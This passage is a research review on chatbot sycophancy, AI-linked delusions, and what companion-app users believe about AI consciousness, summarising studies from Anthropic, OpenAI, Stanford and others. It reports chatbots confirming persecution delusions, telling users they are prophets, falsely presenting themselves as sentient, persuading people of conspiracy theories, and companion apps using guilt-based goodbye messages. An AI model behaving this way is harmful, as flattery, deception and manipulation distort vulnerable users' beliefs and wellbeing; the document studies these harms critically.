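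One rating was for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. It had four levels:

- None: the AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- Mild: it flatters the user or lets a minor error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
- Moderate: it validates a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information.
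- Severe: it confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information.

The model rated 0.076% of the conversations severe, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed for dozens of exchanges that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it told users that they were prophets or divine beings. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude more often validated what the user already believed than invented facts. Most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on.

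The rating measures only the potential for distortion, because it depends on what the chatbot wrote and not on what the user came to believe. Tarot readings were among the ways Claude could distort reality, but someone might ask for one without believing it. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A woman who accepts Claude's judgment that her former boyfriend is a narcissist may be wrong about him, but that wouldn't make her psychotic.

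Sharma's team also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most of these users kept their beliefs. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people who act on a false belief don't always come back to tell the chatbot. But some of the beliefs counted as distorted may be true, because a model reading a single conversation can't check, for example, whether a user's employer really is monitoring him.

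When an event is this rare, even an accurate classifier can get the rate badly wrong. If the model mistakenly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the rate reported. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other. But a conversation that the model rated "severe" and a person rated "moderate" would count as agreement by that standard, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate.

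### More frequent, and better liked

To look for changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different set of conversations, those on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They counted moderate and severe cases of users developing distorted beliefs, leaving moral judgments to the chatbot, or letting it make personal decisions for them. Such cases became more common, particularly after May 2025.

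That was when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't know whether the new models were responsible. Users may have come to trust chatbots more, or different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback. The combined trend also can't show how much of the increase involved false beliefs.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential than to the average conversation. This fits the argument that training on approval can make chatbots more sycophantic, since a developer who rewarded every thumbs-up would reward some of these replies. Nobody knows what the users who left no feedback thought, and some may have found Claude's agreement creepy and left without rating it.

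### OpenAI's estimate

In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. This estimates how many users may be in trouble, not how many ChatGPT has harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. It also includes people with mania but no delusions, and leaves out people whose delusions don't look like an emergency.

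Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how long people continue to show these signs. If the same 560,000 people showed them every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If different people showed them each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be between these two figures, but OpenAI's percentages don't show where.

### Four rates that measure different things

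| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients with AI psychosis | Mental health patients over 40 months | 1 in 7,700 |
| Denmark | Patients with delusions that a chatbot may have contributed to | Psychiatric patients over 33 months | 1 in 4,900 |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | Conversations in one week | 1 in 1,300 |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 1 in 1,400 |

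The last two rates are almost identical only by coincidence. Suppose a million people have an average of ten conversations each in a week, and 0.076% of those ten million conversations, or 7,600, are severe. If each severe conversation involves a different person, 0.76% of users are affected. If each affected person has 20 severe conversations, only 380 people are affected, or 0.038% of users. The same rate per conversation can therefore produce rates per user that differ by a factor of 20.

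The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, where such problems were rare. If none of the severe cases came from those conversations, the rate in the rest would be about 0.13%. An app that people use mainly to talk about their relationships might have a higher rate than Claude even if its replies were no more sycophantic.

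The Vanderbilt figure is the easiest to misuse. Multiplying 0.013% by 800 million ChatGPT users gives about 104,000 people, but this calculation is invalid because the 0.013% is a share of mental health patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. The figure also doesn't give the risk for patients with psychosis who do use one. Suppose that 5% of Vanderbilt's patients had a psychotic disorder and that half of those used chatbots. The 28 cases would then be about 1 in 190 of that group. If doctors had also recorded only one case in five, the true rate would be about 1 in 40. All three assumptions are invented, and researchers can't get the last two numbers from Vanderbilt's records unless clinicians routinely ask their patients about chatbots.

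## Do chatbots cause false beliefs or only repeat them?

Even a complete count of deluded chatbot users would not show how much the chatbots contributed to their delusions. Perhaps the beliefs would have developed anyway. For example, a man might already be convinced that he has a cosmic mission when he tells ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT might only repeat the belief more fluently. Or his messages and the chatbot's replies might make each other more extreme, so that with a different chatbot he would have held the belief less firmly or dropped it.

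Chat logs with delusional statements from both the user and the chatbot don't show whether the chatbot contributed to the user's false beliefs or only repeated them. If it only repeated them, knowing its replies should not help predict the user's next message beyond what the user's earlier messages already predict. If it contributed, the user should restate a belief more often after a reply that endorses it than after one that doesn't, even when the earlier messages were the same. Researchers could test this directly by choosing the replies at random, so that the user's state of mind could not influence which replies they got.

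A chatbot could also contribute to a false belief that it didn't start. The Vanderbilt team called this role "amplifier" and assigned it to the chatbot in most of its cases.

### Nineteen users' logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues, is based on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the logs came through a support group called the Human Line Project. They contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

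The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each a yes-or-no question about a message, such as whether the chatbot claims to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fit the message on a scale from 0 to 10. A yes required a score of at least 7 for most codes and at least 9 for the rest, including those about self-harm and violence.

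Gemini found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, and chatbots presenting themselves as sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in its text but more than 70% in its chart caption, possibly because the chart averages across people. Both figures sound worse than they are, because the signs include summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does.

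To check the coding, three people independently judged 560 messages, 20 for each code. Half were selected from messages Gemini had flagged and half at random. Gemini agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, but it applied codes too often. In the random half, it applied a code 49 times, compared with 25 for the human majority.

Gemini's flags were much more reliable for some codes than for others. The human majority agreed with Gemini on 13 of the 14 messages it flagged for claims of sentience, 8 of the 12 it flagged for a user's delusional thinking, and only 4 of the 13 it flagged for attributing grand significance to the user. The sentience figure is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the published 37.5% for grand significance could be far too high.

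The percentages also depend heavily on a few people. One user's log supplied 31% of all the messages, and two users' logs supplied nearly half.

### What a sample of harmed users leaves out

Every log in the study showed signs of delusion because Moore's team excluded those that did not. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so its finding that 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic is hard to interpret. If chatbots were just as sycophantic with unharmed users, the 80% figure would not be evidence that sycophancy contributed to the delusions.

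Patterns within the logs also leave the cause unclear. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

In a few of the stories, the chatbot added something the user had not supplied, which is evidence that it did more than repeat their beliefs. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another showed the chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it was not sentient, and the chatbot dismissed that evidence. But a third user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, and nobody can know what any of the three would have believed without the chatbot.

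### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Moore's, used the order of messages to look for influence between users and chatbots. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 users' chats and labelled each one by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

Their model predicts each user message from what came before:

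log-odds that the user endorses a delusion = α + β₁C + β₂U

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The user's starting tendency is α, C is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier endorsements, and U is that of the user's own. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each matters. Influence fades every time the user writes:

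new C = e^(−λ) × (old C + chatbot endorsements since the user's last message)

A larger λ means faster fading. U follows the same rule, and a matching pair of equations predicts the chatbot's messages. This gives four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. The one-way model is the same but leaves out C, so the chatbot can echo the user, but the user never responds to the chatbot.

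The two-way model fitted better, by far more than chance would explain. The test statistic was 2,988, whereas adding three useless parameters would produce about 3 on average. But with 180,921 user messages, even a slight improvement produces a huge statistic, and this one made each message less than 1% more probable on average. In these logs, a chatbot's messages almost certainly help to predict the user's, but only modestly.

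The table below lists the published estimates for an average user. Its second column shows how much one endorsement multiplies the odds of another in the next message on that path.

| Path | Effect on the odds | Half-life, in messages by whoever is influenced | Messages with odds raised by at least 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | 0.8 | 30.3% |
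| User to own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.4 | 28.3% |
| Chatbot to own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.5 | 47.1% |

A user who has sent no delusional messages so far in a conversation has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion in their next message. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises that chance to about 8%, but it falls back to 6% by the message after that. One delusional message from the user raises the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion from 7% to 21%.

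Mehta and colleagues conclude that users influence chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. The difference in duration is real but small. By the third message the chatbot's influence is greater, but neither then raises the odds by more than about 10%. A single delusional reply has little lasting effect, but the chatbot's influence builds up because it produces so many of them.

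The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages. A chatbot's replies depend partly on what it has already written, so endorsing a delusion once makes it more likely to do so again. These chatbots tended to continue with delusional material after the user stopped supplying it, which is hard to explain if chatbots only repeat their users.

Mehta's team suggests that chatbots could turn a harmless odd belief into a clinical delusion by making the person more certain of it and keeping it on their mind. That is plausible, but the model tracks what people wrote and doesn't measure how certain they were.

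### What the two-way model assumes

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction does not establish causation. Suppose a woman already believes lottery numbers contain messages for her, and she asks the chatbot an innocent-sounding question about last week's draw. The chatbot tells her that the numbers are meant for her, and she replies that she knew it. In the log, the chatbot's delusional reply comes before her delusional message, so the model would attribute some influence to the chatbot even though she already held the belief.

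The coding could create a similar illusion. Gemini labelled each message with the three previous messages as context, so it might label "yes, exactly" as delusional after a delusional reply but not after a sensible one. The model also treats every label as correct, even though human judges in the check disagreed with a third of the delusional labels Gemini gave to user messages. That check covered only 20 user messages for this code, so the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

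The model also resets all influence to zero when a new conversation begins. People do not forget a belief when they close a chat window, so the model cannot detect a delusion that grows from one night to the next. It doesn't treat replies that challenge the user separately, so it can't show whether disagreement would have helped.

Finally, all 19 people had severe delusional episodes and blamed a chatbot. Someone who read the same replies and was unaffected would not have joined the study, so the estimated influence of chatbots on users is probably higher than it would be for most people.

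### Imitation Reddit users

Simulations avoid these selection problems because researchers can give the same simulated user different replies. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from Reddit users' posting histories. One set came from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and depersonalization. A comparison set came from people who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering, matched as closely as possible to the first group in posting volume and writing style.

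To simulate each user, the researchers gave a small language model five of that person's posts and told it to imitate them. The simulated user then exchanged messages for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a smaller model from the Llama or Qwen families. A separate program rated each message from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts from the first set of forums.

With all three chatbots, the scores of simulated users from those forums rose by about 0.02 per turn, while those of the comparison users fell by a little over 0.01. When the researchers repeated the conversations and told the chatbot at every turn how high the user's latest message had scored, the scores fell by nearly 0.02 per turn. Chatbots without this information tended to elaborate on the user's premise, while those that had it more often asked for clarification or offered support without agreeing.

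Since only the information given to the chatbot had changed, the replies must have affected the simulated users. But this is weak evidence about people. The model playing the user had no belief to defend, and language models tend to follow the direction of a conversation. It also could not get bored, lose sleep or talk to anyone else. The simulation may exaggerate the benefits of the chatbot's replies as much as the harms, because a person with a real delusion would be unlikely to give it up after a few tactful replies.

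The score is also an imperfect measure of false belief. Several of the forums were about depersonalization and derealization, so a message about feeling foggy and detached could score highly without containing any false belief. The score would fall if the chatbot changed the subject, even if the user still held the same beliefs. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the simulations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

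### Experiments with people

Several teams have randomly assigned real people to chatbots with different conversational styles. Their results seem to conflict because the teams compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on a subject such as gun control, and how certain they were of it, before being assigned a chatbot. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. The effect on attitudes came from one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This agrees with the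 number-sequence experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which selected evidence seemed to do more harm than praise did.

Those chatbots were told to flatter users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

Experiments on personal quarrels had a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which covered 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot left participants more convinced they were in the right, and less willing to make up, than an exchange with a chatbot designed to avoid sycophancy. But if the second chatbot challenged people, some of the difference could come from it making them less sure they were right.

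The longest of these experiments suggests that the result depends on which chatbot the sycophantic one is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one.

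This is evidence against a general spiral among ordinary users, although the study's design made one less likely. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and the topics were everyday matters such as careers and habits. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier theories about the universe might have a different effect.

### When flattering advice brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an ordinary chatbot with using none, the comparison that matters most for everyday use. Their 1,500 participants each faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then some of them discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

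People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using the chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. If sycophancy had entrenched their opinions, they would have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers the team asked for predictions had expected. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not reliably drive them apart compared with having no chatbot.

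The likely explanation is that even slanted advice gave people information they lacked, and that they partly discounted the slant. Participants who used AI less than weekly converged less, perhaps because they had not learned to discount its flattery. The ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

This can be reconciled with Batista and Griffiths's results. In their number puzzle and in Chandra and colleagues' simulated conversations, users got all their information through a chatbot that could choose evidence to fit their guesses. In the decision experiment, the chatbot still mentioned opposing arguments, and participants had a full description of the problem. Sycophancy may do the most harm when it removes all contrary evidence.

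Rare but severe harm may also not show up in an average. If a sycophantic chatbot caused one user in 500 to become fixated on a false idea, an experiment on 1,500 people would include about three such cases, and the group results would barely change.

### Persuading people of a conspiracy theory

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can cause a false belief comes from experiments on persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checks.

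In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, belief in the theory started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the ordinary version raised belief by nearly as much, 11.9 points, in a second experiment. One participant's confidence that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49% before the conversation to 99% after it.

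The side the model argued was randomly assigned, so participants' earlier leanings cannot explain the difference. That rules out the strongest version of the claim that chatbots only repeat what users already believe. But this model was told to persuade and allowed to lie, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory.

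The new beliefs could also be reversed within minutes, so they were not delusions, even when participants had been very confident. The researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% confident about the aircraft ended at 10%.

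### What an ethical trial could do

In a decisive trial, healthy people would talk for months with a chatbot that endorses whatever they say, and researchers would count how many became deluded. No responsible ethics committee would approve it, because the harm could include losing a job, a marriage or a life, and the researchers could not promise to undo it. Costello and colleagues could deceive people for a few minutes because they could correct the false beliefs right afterwards.

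The trial would also have to be very large. If one person in 4,000 develops psychosis in a year and the chatbot doubles that risk, researchers would need to follow about 94,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It would be safer to remove sycophancy from chatbots people already use than to expose people to more of it. Researchers could recruit people who discuss an odd belief with a chatbot every day, leave half of them with their usual chatbot, and give the rest a version that neither endorses the belief nor argues against it. Clinicians would interview both groups regularly. If conviction weakened more in the second group, the usual chatbot had been helping to sustain the belief, though it may not have started it. The new version must not argue against the belief, because that might weaken it even if the usual chatbot had not been sustaining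 it.

*Just the Facts* (2026) already uses part of this design in experiments on how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found convincing, and in the second experiment a control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. Patients with delusions would need far more protection than these volunteers, and some participants might open another chatbot when the one in the study stopped agreeing with them.

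Developers could run a larger test whenever they replace a model with a less sycophantic one. They could give the new model to randomly chosen accounts a few weeks early, then compare how often users in each group went on to express fixed false beliefs. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. The logs would still record only what people typed, so developers would also need to interview some of the users who agreed to it.

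Researchers could also study the early stages of a spiral with a harmless belief, such as the idea that houseplants grow better when their owner talks to them. Participants would start out unsure, as in Costello's experiments, and discuss the belief for three weeks with a chatbot that remembered them and either agreed or stayed neutral. Researchers would then show everyone the evidence against it. If participants whose chatbot had agreed gave up the belief less readily, repeated agreement would have made an ordinary mistake harder to correct.

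## What users of AI companions come to believe about them

Most of the false beliefs in these logs and experiments are about the world, such as a conspiracy or a secret message, but some are about the chatbot itself. All 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* misjudged whether their chatbot was sentient, but they were chosen because they had come to harm. Only a minority of ordinary AI companion users seem to believe that AI is conscious, and many grow attached to a companion without believing this.

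### Attachment without belief

A headset user jumps back from a falling virtual cube while knowing it isn't real. Someone who thanks a chatbot, or feels guilty after insulting it, may likewise know that it is software. These reactions are therefore poor evidence of what people believe. But the headset user can reach out and find that the cube isn't there. A Replika user has no similar way to test whether Replika cares about her, because asking it only produces more text. Some laws now require a notice that the companion is AI, which she already knows.

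People also grieve for characters in novels, and psychologists call such one-sided bonds parasocial. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures this kind of bond separately from a sense of mutual awareness. Its questions about the bond cover whether the companion makes the user comfortable, as a friend would, while those about mutual awareness cover whether the user felt that "the AI knew I was there". Readers may feel comfortable with a fictional character, but they rarely feel that the character has noticed them.

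Companions can also produce misleading evidence of feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. Advertising can add to the confusion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) points out that Replika's owners market it as an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient.

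Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to say "my chatbot is conscious". Some people may say it to show loyalty to an online community. Others imagine it for fun, as they might with a cartoon character, while believing the chatbot isn't conscious. A cautious person may treat the chatbot as conscious in case it is, without judging that it is. Among those who do believe it, some would change their minds if they saw good evidence against it, and others would explain the evidence away. Peters compares a belief to a delusion only when it becomes very rigid and starts to damage the person's life.

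Most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. But Peters thinks a newcomer who talks to a fluent chatbot and concludes that it is conscious may be reasoning sensibly, since people also judge each other's consciousness from behaviour. The epistemic harm depends on whether the newcomer would give up the belief after learning more.

### What users say in surveys

Surveys seldom separate these attitudes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans. It defines a companion user as anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which range from amusement to romantic chat. By that definition, 27% of adult internet users are companion users. Using a narrower question, Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that one in ten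 US adults used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) compares about 100 Replika users with about 100 ChatGPT users. *How the World Lives with AI* reports international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US companion users, broadly defined | AI understands me as a person | 43% |
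| US companion users, broadly defined | AI cares about my well-being | 36% |
| Replika users | Some AI is already sentient | 27.7% |
| ChatGPT users | Some AI is already sentient | 8.9% |
| People in many countries | Have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36.3% |

Someone who agrees that AI "cares" may mean it has feelings, or only that it asks how they slept. One person in the Elon survey wrote that AI doesn't care but is "good at making me feel like it does". In the same survey, 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. They could have meant derealization, doubt about what is true, or just losing track of time.

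Replika users were three times as likely as ChatGPT users to think that some AI is already sentient, but Replika may attract people who are inclined to think so. Its users also agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit."

The most attached users may be missing from the evidence. Researchers asked moderators of online companion communities to review the survey for *Large Language Lovers* (2026). The questions about how humanlike people found their companions raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious, so the researchers dropped those questions from the versions for two forums about relationships with AI.

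Differences in wording probably explain much of the disagreement between polls of the general public. In the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, two-thirds of those surveyed thought that tools like ChatGPT had "some degree of consciousness". Yet the polls reviewed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) suggest that most people don't believe current AI has subjective experience. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is very slightly conscious could be counted in that two-thirds and still answer no in the other polls.

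### Whether belief grows with use

The survey behind the Waterloo announcement covered 300 Americans, and according to Futurism, those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to see it as conscious. But people who already see it as conscious may use it more. To find out whether talking to a chatbot changes this belief, researchers have to assign people to talk to one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship, and added different amounts of it:

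new activity = original activity + λ × pattern

The model was warmest at λ = 1, where it joked, simulated emotion and claimed lived experience, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Afterwards, participants rated whether AI seemed conscious when they interacted with it, and whether it really was conscious, with emotions, self-awareness, pleasure and pain. On 100-point scales, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 11 points higher than people who had talked to the cold ones on whether AI seemed conscious, and 5 points higher on whether it really was. Most participants still did not think AI was truly conscious. As with presence, the impression was stronger than the belief, but in this study the belief also shifted.

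Participants rated AI's consciousness only at the end, so this does not show that belief rose as people used the chatbot. The cold versions may have lowered belief as much as the warm ones raised it. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation. A month later, the warm and cold groups differed by only 0.9 points in their belief that AI is conscious, which could easily be due to chance. Repeated conversations may therefore matter, but a single one could also have had an effect that wore off within the month.

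The same study provides clearer evidence of a false belief, because the researchers controlled whether the model could use a participant's earlier chats. Participants could generally tell whether it had access, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it did and 33 when it did not. But among those whose model had no access, friendliness alone made it seem more personalised to them, with people given a warm version rating it 13 points higher on this than people given a cold one.

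### Loneliness and dependence

Most trials of companion use measure wellbeing, not belief. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's paper on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and being distressed without it) and problematic use.

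On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Everybody used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with, and the time of year could explain both changes. With time spent chatting held equal, people assigned to either of the two voices ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

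In the trial's most worrying result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

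Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions of a chatbot increased attachment but left people's emotional and social health no better than cold versions did. People with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. They first rated the chatbot 11 points more engaging than people with cold versions did, but that gap shrank to 4 over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that warm versions caused this in one extra person out of every 23.

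*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness did not predict this. Participants also attributed some mental states to the word games, so a high score on a questionnaire about mental states may not reflect a considered belief.

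### What companions do for people

AI companions can relieve loneliness. According to Peters, an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that they did so about as well as talking to another person. This doesn't contradict the trials, since a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. That study questioned people only once, so it can't show that AI was the reason.

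Some of this comfort might depend on believing that the companion cares. Peters considers when such a belief could be excusable even if it is irrational. He uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence". A belief can be epistemically innocent only if it significantly improves the person's knowledge or understanding in a way they could not otherwise achieve, so comfort alone would not qualify. If a man confides in Replika because he thinks it cares, and so comes to understand his own anger, his belief might have brought such a benefit. But the belief would not be innocent if he could have learned as much while knowing that Replika was software. CIP reports that one in five people would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it isn't "genuine", so some people may not need the false belief.

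Evidence on longer use is less encouraging, but it comes from surveys rather than trials. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers measured all three at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw from others and turn to chatbots, rather than the reverse.

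A year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, has mixed results. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Both outcomes concern wellbeing, so they don't show whether users came to believe anything false.

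### When friends seem like harder work

AI companions could also change what people believe about each other. Ibrahim and colleagues were mainly interested in relationships, and ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. Their three-week trial found no increase in certainty among users of a sycophantic chatbot.

In one study, 228 people rated what support they would want with a personal problem. They valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI. In another, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and rated the sycophantic one higher on both understanding and validation.

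In the third study, 592 people reported what they would expect if they next took their problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood. The average person in that group expected to need more effort than about 57% of the neutral group did. People in the sycophantic group were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

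In the fourth study, the three-week trial, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. In the fifth study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

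Lower satisfaction is a loss of wellbeing. The expectation of effort is a belief, but nobody checked whether it was wrong. A woman who has just told a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may expect her friend to ask awkward questions, and she may well be right. If so, she has not been misled about her friend, although she may now find an ordinary friendship less appealing. Researchers could test whether such expectations are accurate by having participants talk to the person they named and comparing the effort it took with the effort they expected.

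Even an accurate expectation could lead to epistemic harm. If the woman decides she has talked about the quarrel enough and never mentions it to her friend, she misses the awkward questions that might have changed her mind about her sister. The trial found no drop in time spent with others, but people can keep having dinner with a friend every week and no longer tell that friend their problems.

### Teenagers

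All of these trials tested adults. The evidence on adolescents mostly shows how many use companions, not what they believe about them. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a figure of 12% for American teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support. The three-quarters figure includes anyone who had ever tried a companion, perhaps out of curiosity.

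Peters discusses a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after confiding in a chatbot character that had urged him to "come home". He argues that the boy probably believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious. The case shows how serious the harm associated with these products can be, but it doesn't establish what the boy believed. Researchers could learn more, without assigning companions to teenagers, by asking those who already use one whether it seems conscious and, separately, whether they think it is, then asking again a year later.

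### Role-play

Role-play makes it especially hard to judge what users believe, because they write things they know are untrue. A person who tells a vampire on Character.AI that she will love him forever may only be making up a story. In Peters's terms, she may be affirming this in imagination while believing the opposite.

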